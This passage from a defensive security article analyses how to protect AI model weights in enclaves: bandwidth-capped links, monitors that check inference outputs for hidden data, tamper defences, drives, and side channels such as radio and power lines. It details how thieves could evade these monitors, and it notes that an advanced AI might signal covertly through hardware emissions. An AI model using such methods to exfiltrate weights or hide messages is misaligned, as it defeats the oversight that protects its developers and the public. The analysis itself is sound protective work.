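With 16-fold compression, the thief has to send 313 GB. A link slow enough to make this take 90 days carries 3.5 GB a day, which is also the limit for legitimate work in the enclave. A public service with 1 TB of output a day needs nearly 300 times as much. For this and other uses, the table shows how long the theft would take over a link just fast enough for each.

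| Use of the link | Data per day | Rate | Time to send 313 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s | 7.5 hours |
| Public service with compressed text | 90 GB | 8.3 Mbit/s | 3.5 days |
| 500 researchers and their agents, compressed | 9.4 GB | 0.9 Mbit/s | 33 days |
| The 90-day cap | 3.5 GB | 320 kbit/s | 90 days |
| Serial line at 115,200 baud | 1 GB | 92 kbit/s | 10 months |
| All the text that 500 people can read | 180 MB | 17 kbit/s | Almost 5 years |

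*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that weights are generally harder to compress than text, and to that extent compression helps the company more than the thief. But the public service would still send out 26 times too much data after compressing its text. A company that wants to offer its best model to the public therefore can't keep a 5 TB file safe for 90 days with a slow link alone.

Internal use comes much closer to fitting under the cap, with an estimate for 500 researchers that is less than three times the limit. The group could probably stay below 3.5 GB a day by sending out only plans and final results. At 1.5 bits per token, 3.5 GB is enough for 18.5 billion tokens a day, or 37 million for each researcher. The serial line would also be fast enough to carry everything the researchers could read themselves.

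Standard equipment runs at fixed speeds, so the company can't choose just any rate. Ethernet at 10 Mbit/s would let a thief send the 313 GB in less than three days. A company that needs a cap of 320 kbit/s has to find hardware with a maximum speed below that and accept the lost capacity.

### Adding the chance of detection

A slow link also gives the security team more days to notice the theft. If the team has the same chance p of detecting it each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is:

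chance of success = (1 − p)^T

T is the length of the theft in days. The thief has a 1 − p chance of going unnoticed each day, and has to go unnoticed on all T days.

| Daily chance of detection | 7-day theft | 90-day theft | 1-year theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| 1% | 93% | 40% | 3% |
| 5% | 70% | 1% | Almost zero |

Brown and colleagues use a daily detection chance of 0.1 per cent in their model of a theft because they expect an attacker to adjust the activity to keep the risk low. At that level, a 90-day theft succeeds nine times out of ten. Reducing the thief's chance of success to 1 per cent requires a daily detection chance of about 5 per cent.

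Their model also shows why compression is valuable to a thief who wants to stay hidden. It assumes a public text service with 100 million daily users and an AI model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. The thief controls 200,000 of the accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of the bits sent to them. The thief can therefore take only 0.6 GB a day, or 0.02 per cent of the service's traffic.

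At that rate, sending the whole file would take 6,000 days, and the thief's chance of success would be about 0.2 per cent. If the thief could make the file 32 times smaller, the theft would take 188 days and succeed 83 per cent of the time. That much compression leaves half a bit per parameter, which noticeably damaged the small model in the experiments. On the same assumptions, if each user also received one image a day, stealing the compressed file would take less than four days.

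Brown and colleagues note that their model does not include the higher risk of detection that comes with greater activity. To extend the model, suppose that doubling the speed of the theft doubles the daily chance of detection. A theft at full speed might take 90 days with a 1 per cent daily risk, and one at half speed would take 180 days with a 0.5 per cent daily risk. The thief succeeds about 40 per cent of the time in both cases, because the chance of avoiding detection for T days at a daily risk of p is (1 − p)^T, which is close to e^(−pT) when p is small, and pT is the same in both cases.

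If the risk of detection rises more steeply than the speed, a thief does better by copying the weights slowly. This is likely when the team looks for unusual volumes of traffic, since small transfers blend into normal variation. If the risk barely depends on speed, for instance because the team is most likely to find the malicious software itself, the thief does better by copying them quickly, which a fixed-rate link prevents.

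The team also needs time to respond. If it takes two days to investigate an alarm and disconnect the enclave, an alarm in the last two days of the theft comes too late. Over the link for the compressed public service, the theft takes 3.5 days, so the alarm must come in the first day and a half. With a 10 per cent daily chance of detection, the delay raises the thief's chance of success from 69 to 85 per cent. A two-day delay makes little difference to a 90-day theft.

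### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

The company can use the three kinds of theft that Rinberg and colleagues distinguish to decide how much it must rely on detection. For the 313 GB file, any link above 29 Mbit/s allows a fast theft, which takes less than a day. Between 29 Mbit/s and 320 kbit/s, the theft takes from a day to 90 days, and the result depends on the security team. Below 320 kbit/s, the theft takes more than 90 days and counts as the third kind.

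A link fast enough to carry the public service's uncompressed text is well within the range that allows a fast theft. Compressing the text would allow a slower link and give the team 3.5 days. The company would then have to rely on monitoring to slow a thief enough for the theft to take months.

The link needs a cap even if, as in the objection mentioned earlier, the people running a public service would soon notice a link full of stolen weights. A thief who uses only a tenth of the link takes ten times as long but leaves most of the service working. The cap gives the team a known minimum time however the thief divides up the traffic.

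The objection is a good reason not to treat 7.5 hours as a forecast of how long a real theft from a public service would take. It is weaker for a research enclave, where researchers may queue large results to go out overnight, so a link that is full until morning could look normal. The company could reduce this problem by recording how much data each job should send and comparing those records with the total sent.

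### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who wants to leave the service working can hide stolen data in the model's answers. When a model could continue a sentence with several suitable words, the thief's software can choose among them based on the next bits of the stolen file. Rinberg and colleagues designed a method called inference verification to detect this (inference means running a model to produce answers).

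The service records each prompt, the answer and the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and runs the same model on them with the same seed. An honest server should have chosen almost exactly the same tokens. Rounding differences between chips can change some tokens, but in the experiments only about 2 per cent of positions had more than one plausible token, and a thief can safely hide data only in those positions. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the verification server can process all the tokens at once.

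Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four public models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could send less than 0.5 per cent of the data that the same traffic could otherwise carry, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long.

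The paper gives two rates of false alarms for this result, below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. The rate applies to individual tokens, so in honest answers of 500 tokens, 1 per cent means five false alarms per answer, while 0.01 per cent means one in every 20 answers.

The server can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Both samples are small for a service that handles millions of requests a day, although the check could still miss the hidden data in a sampled answer.

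For the public service with 1 TB of output a day, 0.5 per cent leaves the thief 5 GB a day. Sending the compressed 313 GB file would take about two months, compared with almost three years for the full 5 TB. Verification slows a hidden theft a great deal, but compression removes much of that delay.

A thief who doesn't mind setting off an alarm can still use the link's full capacity. The method also works only if the verification server hasn't been compromised, the records are complete and the thief can't predict which answers the server will check. The server needs its own copy of the weights, so it is another place to steal them from. Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting how much data the server can send out, which is easy because it only has to report its decisions. If an intruder controls every computer in the enclave, including this server, verification gives no protection and only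 the speed of the link limits the theft.

### Recognising a slow leak

Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) showed in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that this decision is difficult. They tested a rule that sounded an alarm at the first token the original method classified as dangerous. The rule missed every leak by an attacker who did not know the random seed and raised a false alarm in nearly all sequences of 250 honest answers.

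Their own monitor combines evidence from many answers. It first measures how often, and by how much, the tokens in honest answers differ from the verification server's choices. It then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when an answer contains an unusual difference and can fall when it does not. As long as the server is honest, the expected score never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches the alarm threshold of 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for errors in the initial measurements, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and equipment stay similar to those in the measurements.

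On four models, the monitor caught every leak by an attacker without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. These leaks carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. An attacker who knows the seed can limit the changes to tokens that were almost tied with another choice, so the changes look like rounding differences. The monitor caught such a leak on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught nothing within 250 answers even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's answers varied more even without a leak.

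A longer test might have caught some of these leaks. A thief who could keep sending 0.030 bits per token unnoticed would need about 82 trillion tokens to steal the 313 GB file. The public service, which sends 500 billion tokens a day as identifiers, would send that many in five and a half months. The research enclave on the 320 kbit/s link would take about 12 years, even if it compressed the text. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key at 0.030 bits per token would take fewer than 10,000 tokens.

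## Ways around a slow link

Someone inside the building could replace a fixed-rate link, run a cable around it or carry the weights out on a drive. The servers could also leak data through radio waves, sound or their power cables. Some valuable secrets are small enough to cross even a very slow link in seconds.

### What "tamper-resistant" means for a link

A fixed-rate link's only protection against tampering is that no command can make it faster. Its parts are likely to be cheap and simple, so a technician could probably replace them with faster ones in minutes.

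Protection against someone with physical access takes three forms. Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open or alter. Tamper evidence, such as a broken seal, shows afterwards that someone has tampered with it. Tamper response makes the device react at once to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, relies on tamper response. Each chip sits in an enclosure that erases the chip's secret keys if anyone tries to open the enclosure, and can also disable the chip permanently.

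A sensor in a slow link's enclosure could respond to tampering by disconnecting the link, which has no keys to erase. But a false alarm would cut off legitimate work, and an attacker could cause one on purpose.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends starting with tamper evidence, such as seals, locks and cameras, because existing data centres could add it within one to three years. It gives tamper resistance a lower priority because companies will probably develop it anyway to protect model weights.

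Tamper evidence alone comes too late to protect a slow link. In the earlier example, a thief compresses a 5 TB model to 313 GB and the link is capped at 320 kbit/s. If someone replaced that link with a 10 Mbit/s one, the thief could send out the file in less than three days. With a gigabit link, it would take 42 minutes. An inspector who came once a week might not find the broken seal until after the weights had gone.

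Guards might arrive too late to stop a transfer. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adopts US government rules for rooms that hold classified information, which require someone to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the information is stored. In 15 minutes, a gigabit link can carry 112 GB, more than a third of the file, so the alarm has to disconnect the link automatically.

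### Physical changes and how to prevent them

The table lists four ways to defeat the link by changing hardware, with the main defences against each.

| Attack | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Replace the slow part with a faster one | Seals, two-person access, independent traffic counters |
| Run another cable out of the enclave | Inspection against a cable plan, blocked ports |
| Connect through a maintenance port | Removing the port or keeping its network inside the enclave |
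| Supply a part that is faster than specified | Tests at excess speed, two limiting parts from different makers |

An attacker must reach the part to replace it, and attackers have often gained such access by posing as staff. RAND cites a London case in which criminals posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders on a bank's computers. The SL5 draft requires at least two people with the highest clearance to be present whenever anyone is in the areas that house the enclaves. They escort all visitors, including suppliers' technicians, and log what the visitors do.

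A two-person rule forces an attacker to recruit both people or deceive one of them. Deception may be easier than it sounds. RAND warns that spies can conceal who they work for and invent a goal that the employee supports. The company can make collusion harder by changing the pairs often. It also needs to keep its cameras and electronic locks on a separate network, since an intruder who controlled them could hide a visit to the link. RAND describes a group that gained access to hundreds of thousands of one supplier's security cameras.

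A seal helps only if an attacker cannot copy it. One design sets the device in transparent resin filled with reflective particles. The particles settle in a random pattern, which an inspector can compare with a photograph taken when the device was new. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for checking how data centres use their chips. In that system, seals are never the only defence against tampering, and guards and inspectors must confirm that every device is correctly wired and installed.

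Independent traffic counters like those in Greenblatt's design can detect a replacement that the guards miss. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops a related idea for inspectors checking compliance with an international agreement on AI. Devices on every wire leaving the data centre compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the traffic. An inspector can later ask for the original data and check it against the fingerprint. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

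A company guarding its own weights could use simpler devices that only count bytes. On an ordinary connection, the security team must judge whether a day of heavy traffic is suspicious. But a 320 kbit/s link can't carry more than 3.5 GB a day, so a higher count proves that someone has changed the hardware or that the counter is faulty. A counter that checks every second could disconnect a gigabit replacement after about 125 MB.

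The counters measure only the traffic on the cables they are attached to. If someone adds another cable, the weights can leave through it while the counters show normal totals. The company therefore needs a plan of every cable that crosses the boundary, and inspectors who trace the actual cables and compare them with the plan. It can also block unused ports, so that a new cable is harder to connect, and run all the cables through one small opening, where an extra one is easier to notice.

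Some routes around a slow link exist from the start. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that thieves can send weights out through management networks as well as the main network. Management networks let engineers restart or repair a server remotely, even when its main software has failed. A single gigabit management port that leads outside the enclave would defeat the bandwidth cap. Engineers can manage the servers from inside the enclave instead, but this means more visits by people who could tamper with the link.

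A design that needs little maintenance reduces this conflict. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, with fixed software, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND believes they can be built today with proven technology but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions would not suit most users.

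### Parts that are faster than they should be

A part can exceed its rated speed without any sabotage. Manufacturers normally promise that a part will work at speeds up to its rating, but they may not test whether it fails at higher speeds. They may also improve the part later or sell a faster one under the old label. A buyer who needs the part to stay below a certain speed has to measure how fast it can run.

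In an acceptance test, engineers send known data into the part at its rated speed and then at two, four, ten and a hundred times that speed, and record how much arrives intact at each speed. If the part still delivers correct data well above its rated speed, it is unsuitable. They should repeat the test at different temperatures and supply voltages, because both can affect how fast electronics respond.

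A malicious supplier could build a part that passes this test and speeds up only after receiving a secret signal. X-rays or a complete teardown might reveal the extra circuits. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Because a teardown destroys the part, the company could buy ten, choose one at random for the link and take several of the others apart. A single altered part would have a 10 per cent chance of ending up in the link, and if the supplier had altered all ten, every teardown could reveal the change.

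A supplier can remain compromised for a long time. RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company, which gave them access to the classified messages of dozens of countries for decades.

The company can reduce its reliance on any one supplier by putting two limiting parts from different makers in series. All data must pass through both, so the slower one sets the speed. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each maker, and the attempts were independent, the chance of corrupting both would be 1 per cent. The attempts would not be independent if both makers bought the same chip from a third company, or if one technician installed both parts. The parts should therefore have different designs and sit in separate locked enclosures.

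Using rate limiters from two suppliers would extend the SL5 draft's rule for encryption devices, which follows the NSA's "Rule of Two". Thiergart and colleagues do not require this for rate limiters, but the same reasoning applies, since the protection holds if either device works as intended.

### Drives and other physical media

The SL5 draft allows encrypted physical media for large transfers, and these are a very fast route out of the enclave. One 20 TB drive a day carries as much data as a link running at about 1.9 Gbit/s, almost 6,000 times the 320 kbit/s cap. The compressed 313 GB file would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

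RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month covers data carried on discs, so it would rule out a drive carrying more than that. Thiergart and colleagues don't limit how much data can be moved on physical media, but ask for "appropriate physical safeguards". Without such a limit, security depends on the encryption keys, custody of the drives and the people who approve each transfer.

Someone who steals an encrypted drive can't read it without the key. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights with keys of at least 256 bits, which are far too long to guess. But if the enclave's computers have the key, an intruder who controls them can send it over the slow link in less than a millisecond. An accomplice then only has to steal the drive. A separate device should therefore create the key, encrypt everything written to the drive and never reveal the key to the enclave's computers.

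The company can also divide a key so that no single employee can use it. One custodian holds a random string of 256 bits, and the other holds the key with its bits flipped wherever the random string has a 1. Neither string alone gives any information about the key, but together they restore it. The SL5 draft suggests this kind of split knowledge to enforce its rule that two people, at least one with the highest clearance, must authorise sensitive operations on the weights.

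RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each copy of the full weights. The approvers need a reliable way to know what is on the drive, because an encrypted drive of research results looks the same as one of weights. Size may not reveal the contents either, since a training update can be as large as the model. Someone has to check the data before it is encrypted, on a computer that the intruder doesn't control.

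The protection that encrypting a drive provides also depends on where the drive is sent. If only equipment in another weight enclave can decrypt it, the weights remain behind a slow link when they arrive. But if the drive goes to an ordinary office, the computers there decrypt whatever the intruder put on it. Encryption protects the drive in transit but not from an intruder who controls the receiving computer.

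The company has to keep custody of each drive during the journey and afterwards. It can number its drives, send them in sealed containers with two couriers and confirm that each one arrives. It must also account for broken drives, since RAND lists discarded storage among the easy ways to steal data. Destroying broken drives inside the enclave avoids this problem.

Thieves can also bring their own storage. Starting at SL3, RAND recommends meticulous searches of the premises for unauthorised devices, for example once a month. At SL4, it bans devices near the equipment that stores the weights. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt notes that metal detectors would miss storage made without metal. He also imagines a small robot, hidden in the building during construction, that later drills its way out with the data. He still thinks forcing thieves to use such methods would be a big win.

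### Radio, sound, power lines and cooling pipes

Electronic equipment emits radio waves, heat and vibration, and its power use varies. Software can control some of these effects to send a message. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model might use its hardware's radio emissions to communicate secretly. Such a channel bypasses the slow link, so its capacity adds to the link's.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys experiments on these channels and ways to block them. The table gives some of the rates and how long sending the 313 GB file would take at each one.

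| Channel | Rate | Needs a hidden transmitter? | Time for 313 GB | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kbit/s at very short range | No | 97 days | Metal enclosure, jamming |
| Changes in a processor's power use | 1 kbit/s | No | 79 years | Power filters, added noise |
| Magnetic fields through a metal cage | 40 bit/s over 1.5 metres | No | About 2,000 years | Too slow to need any |
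| Ultrasound through air | 800 kbit/s over 0.7 metres | Yes | 36 days | Enclosure, inspection |
| Vibration through steel | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm | Yes | 41 hours | Air gaps, soft mounts |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimate) | Yes | A month or more | Grounding, a gap in the water |

An intruder who has only hacked the servers cannot use the channels that need a hidden transmitter. Of the rest, only radio comes close to the 320 kbit/s cap, and it needs a receiver nearby. In the experiment with memory chips, the range was about 3 metres when the computer had an ordinary metal case. The rate through a 15 cm concrete wall was 100 kbit/s, so the theft would take more than nine months. A thief who can place a receiver that close to the servers may have easier ways to remove the weights.

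Hidden hardware makes it much harder to stop data from bypassing a slow link. IAPS warns that attackers could alter cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. Cooling pipes are hard to secure because both the metal and the water can carry sound, and the water can also carry electrical signals. MIRI suggests breaking the path by letting the water fall through air into a transparent tank, and grounding the water in the tank.

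Power cables are another difficult case, because a filter that lets power through also lets some slow signals pass. MIRI calculates that a cable with a typical high-security filter could still carry between 10 and 67 kbit/s in theory. A group of eight racks with 64 power cables could then leak 0.6 to 4.3 Mbit/s, several times the cap. MIRI expects that adding unpredictable noise to each cable would reduce its leak to tens of bits per second.

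The defences weaken the signal or strengthen the noise, which lowers the maximum rate of any channel. A radio channel 1 GHz wide stays below 1 kbit/s only if the signal reaching the receiver is at least about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing metal enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion across much of the relevant frequency range. The SL5 draft requires this level of shielding, or an equivalent, for racks that process protected models, but lists the exact level as an open question. MIRI points out that such shielding is difficult because AI racks need openings for air, power and fibre, and proposes a cheaper enclosure with a jammer inside.

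MIRI keeps the cost down by tolerating a leak of a few kilobits per second. It calculates that sending a model of 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each (70 GB) at 5 kbit/s would take more than three years. The 313 GB file would take almost 16 years at that rate, and the leak would add less than 2 per cent to what a thief could send over the 320 kbit/s link. Small models are less safe, since a thief who could compress the 70 GB model to 1 bit per parameter could send it in about five months.

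The parts for MIRI's design would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of their value. This estimate assumes mass production and excludes the cost of guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices would destroy or disable equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

These estimates come from a three-week research sprint, and MIRI has not built or tested the design. The survey is also about a different adversary, a data centre owner who has agreed to international monitoring and wants to cheat without being caught. That owner loses if inspectors find a single hidden transmitter, whereas a weight thief can accept being caught once the weights are out. MIRI's conclusion that the defender has the advantage may therefore not apply to weight theft. In other ways, a weight enclave is easier to defend, because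 its owner wants the protection to work, chooses the hardware and can inspect everything, while the thief has to get equipment into a building that someone else controls.

If time is short, MIRI would first block the fast channels that need no hidden hardware, mainly radio waves from standard parts and signals in power lines. The same priority makes sense for a weight enclave, because a remote intruder could try these channels without first tampering with the servers.

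### Keys, adapters and research ideas

A slow link cannot protect small secrets. A 256-bit key may be worth as much as the model if an encrypted copy of the weights exists outside the enclave, for instance in a backup. A key that signs software updates could help an intruder take over more equipment. Such keys need hardware that can use them without revealing them.

Adapters are larger than keys but still small. The 100 MB adapter in the earlier example would take 2.4 hours to send at 1 GB a day, and 42 minutes at 320 kbit/s. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that compressing the legitimate traffic with a weaker model, and slowing the link to match, would extend the 2.4 hours to about a day. Keeping the adapter secret for 90 days would require a cap of about 100 bits per second, roughly the rate at which one person can read, according to RAND. An adapter is useless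 without the model it modifies, so the danger is greatest when that model is public or the thief already has it.

Research ideas can be even smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report based partly on the views of 20 experts, examines how to protect the methods that make AI models better or cheaper. Some of the most important ideas have no natural "size defense" because they are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, so a thief might not need the link at all. Even a 100 KB research paper would cross the 320 kbit/s link in 2.5 seconds.

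The methods used to build a model may be worth more than its weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while a stolen model is only one product. But a stolen model is useful straight away, and the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a method.

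The main recommendation for protecting ideas is to divide up knowledge so that few people and computers hold all of it. This could disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to discuss ideas but seldom need to copy a model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so a slow link gives some protection to ideas that a thief could learn only by studying the model.

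### Imitation and misuse in place

A thief can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, which is why the SL5 draft lists outputs among the assets to protect. A bandwidth cap does little to prevent this, because the link must still carry answers. At 1.5 bits per token, a billion tokens of compressed answers would cross the 320 kbit/s link in about 80 minutes.

In the SL5 design, an outsider who wanted to imitate the model by collecting its answers would still have to get those answers out of the larger closed network. A public service gives answers to anyone who pays, so it has to rely on per-account limits and on spotting customers who collect answers in bulk. Keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave, which the draft suggests as a way to save bandwidth, would probably also make imitation harder, because an imitator would see only the final answers.

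An intruder could even train the imitation inside the enclave. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB, which the 320 kbit/s link could carry out in 28 hours. Greenblatt thought the training would be very hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for some time. He also doubted that it would be much easier than training a model elsewhere, unless chips had become extremely scarce.

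An intruder who only wants to use the model doesn't have to send its weights over the link. At 320 kbit/s, the link can carry 10,000 tokens of uncompressed text a second, far more than the intruder would need to receive instructions for a weapon or the code for a cyberattack. Such misuse ends when the company removes the intruder or shuts down the model. Until then, the company has to control who can run the model and monitor what they ask it to do.
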